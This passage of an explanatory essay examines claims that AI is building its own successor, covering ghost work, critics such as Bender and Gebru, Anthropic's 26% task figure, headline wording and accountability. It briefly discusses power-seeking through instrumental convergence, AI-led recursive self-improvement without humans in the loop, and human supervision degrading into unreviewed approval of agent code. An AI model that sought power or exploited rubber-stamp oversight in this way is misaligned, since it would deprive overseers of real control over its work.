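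Gray and Suri expect such work to continue, because each time software takes over a task, companies find new tasks just beyond what it can do. Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) points listeners to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a later research project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2025) lists ghost work among the ways the AI business dehumanises people.

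The timing of the hidden human work matters. The Information reported in 2024 that staff in India had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales at Amazon's cashierless shops in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said the reviewers' main job was to label footage to improve the system. The two accounts differ on whether people were doing much of the job that customers credited to a machine, or mostly teaching a machine that did the job itself.

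The experts who write and correct training examples for language models are teachers in this sense. Suppose they spend 1,000 hours on a model that then writes 10 million articles. That is about a third of a second of their work per article. They made a real contribution to the model, but it would be odd to say they wrote the kettle article.

The argument is much stronger against the claim that AI builds AI, because in that case the model is the product. Anthropic based its index on internal documents and Slack messages, which may omit outside contractors' work. If contractors had done 5,000 tasks beyond the 15,000 that Anthropic counted, and Claude had led none of them, the share of tasks Claude led would fall from 26% to 19.5%.

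Products sold as automation may include some human labour, but data workers also use AI. In 2023 researchers at the Swiss university EPFL paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. Companies that buy "human" data may therefore get some machine output.

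### What kind of thing AI is

Henry Farrell (political science), Alison Gopnik (psychology), Cosma Shalizi (statistics) and James Evans (sociology) argue in a 2025 *Science* article that people have miscategorized large models. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. The price of copper summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know about copper, but nobody thinks the price is intelligent. A language model similarly summarizes a vast amount of human writing in a form that anyone can query.

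The computer scientist Jaron Lanier reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *There Is No A.I.* He sees AI as a tool, and a language model as a form of collaboration among the people whose work went into it. He wants companies to trace which people contributed most to an output and to credit or pay them. That would reveal the human authors behind the output, but nobody has a reliable way to do it for a model trained on trillions of words.

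Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to treating AI as a separate species. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in control. They use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its near future and advise on how to treat it. They predict that even if AI methods improve quickly, organisations will take decades to rebuild their work around them.

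These arguments don't settle what the technology can do. Markets crash and bureaucracies ruin people's lives without anyone intending it, and Farrell and Shalizi have compared AI to both. An AI agent that edits code all night and starts a training run also acts in a way that the price of copper doesn't. It could do this without being a creature, so classing AI with markets and bureaucracies is a good argument against calling it a species but a weaker one against the claim that AI builds AI.

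The rapid rise in the share of tasks that Claude leads at Anthropic is weak evidence against the prediction of decades of slow adoption. Anthropic makes AI, employs programmers and doesn't have to pay retail prices for its own model, so it is about the easiest place for AI to spread. A hospital or a tax office would be a much better test.

### Who gains from the claim

In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders warn that their products could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Critics can reinforce this message. In 2021, the historian Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts as true and presents them as bad news. For example, a columnist who warns that AI is about to replace us accepts that it can, without requiring the company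 to prove it.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, attribute the claims to ideology. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, they group seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who dream of a superior kind of mind have directed money and talent towards a system that has no defined purpose and that nobody can test properly. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Grba adds science fiction, religious longing and charlatanism to these influences.

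The history of an idea can explain why people like it, but can't show that it is false. People also reached this idea in more than one way. Samuel Butler wrote about machine successors in 1863, twenty years before Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics". Some members of these movements welcome succession, while others campaign to stop it.

Grba's own objection to the danger is that he sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This does not answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he is criticising, because Bostrom relies on instrumental convergence, in which power is only a means to some other goal. There are good objections to Bostrom's argument.

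The commercial motive is easier to document. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يقود بناء «أجياله اللاحقة»* reports the 26% figure alongside Anthropic's planned sale of shares. But commercial interests can also discourage such claims. The same report raises the question of how investors can price a company whose managers warn about the source of its value. It also notes that companies must disclose known risks before a listing. Some warnings may therefore protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI has postponed its own listing, and Altman cited its safety problems as a reason.

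A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, and METR, an outside organization, has checked part of this one. It judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This doesn't confirm the 26% figure, and readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, but it makes it hard to argue that such claims are only rhetoric.

The companies also deny the strongest version of the claim. Anthropic says it has not crossed the threshold of recursive self-improvement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). Elon Musk has claimed that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before it, but conceded that the process isn't fully automated.

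LaCroix and colleagues could answer that such denials are the retreat they describe. But Anthropic said that none of the work was fully autonomous when it announced the 26% figure, before anyone had objected. Musk's boast and his concession are harder to reconcile, because "built by the one before it" cannot mean that people still do a good part of the building.

### What critics have said since the companies published their numbers

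Critics have not softened much since Anthropic published its figures on code in June 2026 and on research in September. In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an 8 September episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Hanna and Bender challenged Altman's claim that the world had already entered "the Singularity". t3n's *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (2026) reports Gebru and Bender's warning against breathless talk of superintelligence. The podcast's 16 November episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), lists Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* among the texts under discussion.

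*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) argues that doomers and boosters are alike because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. It appeared on 17 September, the day Anthropic released its automation index, and Jacobin's essay appeared the day before, so neither is a reply to the index. Bender and colleagues list their own book first among their recommendations, so dismissing claims because of a commercial motive would mean dismissing theirs too.

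Inevitability also poorly describes what the companies now claim. Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, quotes Anthropic's statement that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down.

Other sceptics have addressed the evidence more directly. Kapoor helped run the July experiment in which Claude did all the engineering for two research papers and the original authors rejected both. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in September that a kind of recursive self-improvement had gone on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. He said that attempts to have models train new systems had brought small improvements and no great creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against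 superintelligence, read Anthropic's charts as showing research moving ever closer to full autonomy, which he thinks may be the worst idea in history.

Thickstun and Aguirre could agree on every number, since Thickstun describes how the work is done now and Aguirre describes where the trend leads. There is a similar difference in thezvi's *AI #155*, which complains that sceptics keep moving the goalposts and quotes a writer who says recursive self-improvement is happening "in some form". That was true years ago by Thickstun's definition, but the version that frightens people, with no humans in the loop, still isn't happening.

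The complaint about goalposts is fair in some cases, because critics make predictions too. In a 2020 paper, Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had GPT-2, an early language model, complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. That same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost without error. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's main thesis, that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, but their claim about arithmetic was the part anyone could check.

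Other warnings have held up better. In 2021, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that readers would trust fluent machine text that no person was accountable for. A 2025 audit of American newspapers estimated that about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated. Very few of the flagged articles it checked included a disclosure.

Some of the critics' evidence is out of date. Techtonic's notes on *The AI Con* cite a study of 25,000 workers in which AI saved people an average of 3% of their time. Those were ordinary employees using the chatbots of 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about engineers who run dozens of agents in late 2026. The study is still useful because most people don't work at Anthropic.

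### Three sentences compared

| | "Claude leads 26% of the research" | "AI is now building its own successor" | "A new digital species" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a definition? | Yes. Claude completes most of a task from a general request, and a person supervises. | The headline has none, but the story under it defines "leads". | No. Suleyman asked his audience not to take it too literally. |
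| Is there a number? | 26% of development tasks in August 2026, with none fully autonomous | The same 26%, in the story | No |
| Who checked it? | Claude models did the rating. Anthropic wants outside bodies to verify such figures. | The story relies on Anthropic's figures. | Nobody, as it makes no claim that anyone could test |
| Who acts in the sentence? | Claude | "AI", with no company or staff | The new species |

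In the claim "Claude leads 26% of the research", the word "leads" is rhetorical. In ordinary English, the person who leads a project decides where it is going, and at Anthropic that person is still an employee. "Research" also overstates the claim a little, because the index covers engineering too. A plainer version with the same figure would be: "By Claude's own rating, our staff had Claude do most of the work on 26% of development tasks and supervised it."

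The verb in Scripps News' headline *AI is now building its own successor* (18 September 2026) goes beyond description. People still closely directed about three-quarters of the tasks at the time and supervised the rest, so "helping to build" would have been accurate. ABC News used those words in its headline about the same announcement, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). It also attributed the claim to Anthropic, while Scripps News stated it as fact.

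Headlines of this kind had been common for months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) announced in April that "AI is now building AI", mainly because an Anthropic manager had said that AI wrote nearly 100% of the company's code. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* goes on to ask whether AI will outsmart us, and Vlădescu's title describes AI as making its own offspring. Booth's (2026) title, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, is just as dramatic, but it implies that people are trying to make this happen.

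The stories are usually more careful than their headlines, so a reader who sees only the headline misses their clarifications. Scripps News explains that a human mainly reviews and approves the work that Claude leads. At one point it even understates Claude's part, reporting that 90% of Anthropic's research and development involves Claude "in some capacity". ABC News explains that the company means Claude does large chunks of that work under close human direction.

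The phrase "a new digital species" describes almost nothing. In his 2024 talk, Suleyman supported it with a list of abilities, such as memory and planning, that anyone can test a model for. But the word "species" also suggests a living thing with interests of its own, and he provided no evidence for that. By 2025 he was promoting something quite different, which he called "humanist superintelligence". His essay on it, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, describes AI that is carefully calibrated and kept within limits, which is not how people usually describe a species.

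### Money, law and blame

Inaccurate wording can still have effects. Bender (2026) points out that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a grant proposal, and argues that it has been a marketing term ever since. Dagens PS's *Nu förbättrar AI sig själv* reports that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in May 2026, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, to build AI that improves itself in an accelerating loop. The company's name matched what investors wanted to hear, although they may have cared more that its founders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

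Funding attracted by promises about AI can disappear when those promises fail. Mitchell describes how excitement about AI brought in funding before the collapses of the 1970s and late 1980s, and she expected the cycle to continue. People in the field therefore have a reason to dislike exaggeration as much as Bender does.

Politicians have also adopted this language. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. In California, a bill on AI safety referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that speculative, human-like portrayals of AI prevailed, with little on infrastructure or the power of large companies. They searched for papers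 in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover how researchers interpreted the later measurements.

Bareis and colleagues worry that such language draws attention away from harm that AI does today. That can happen, but frightening language about machines can also lead to legislation that holds people responsible for them. The California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety tests and made companies liable for damage. Scripps News describes a newer federal proposal under which developers could face up to 20 years in prison for breaking a ban on superintelligence.

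The effect on blame may be more troubling in everyday cases. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms shifts apparent agency away from the developers and institutions behind a system. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, similarly insist that generative AI systems are products, not people.

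In a 2024 case, for example, Air Canada denied liability for wrong advice about bereavement fares that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and made the airline pay. The case was easy because the airline had plainly chosen to put the chatbot on its own website. It will be harder to assign blame when an agent has chosen its own steps over several days and an engineer has approved the result.

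The claim that AI works "under human supervision" can also be rhetoric. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers can end up approving code without properly reviewing it if agents produce it faster than anyone can check. A company could then truthfully report that a person had approved every change, even though nobody had understood most of them. Cao would rather measure how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is.
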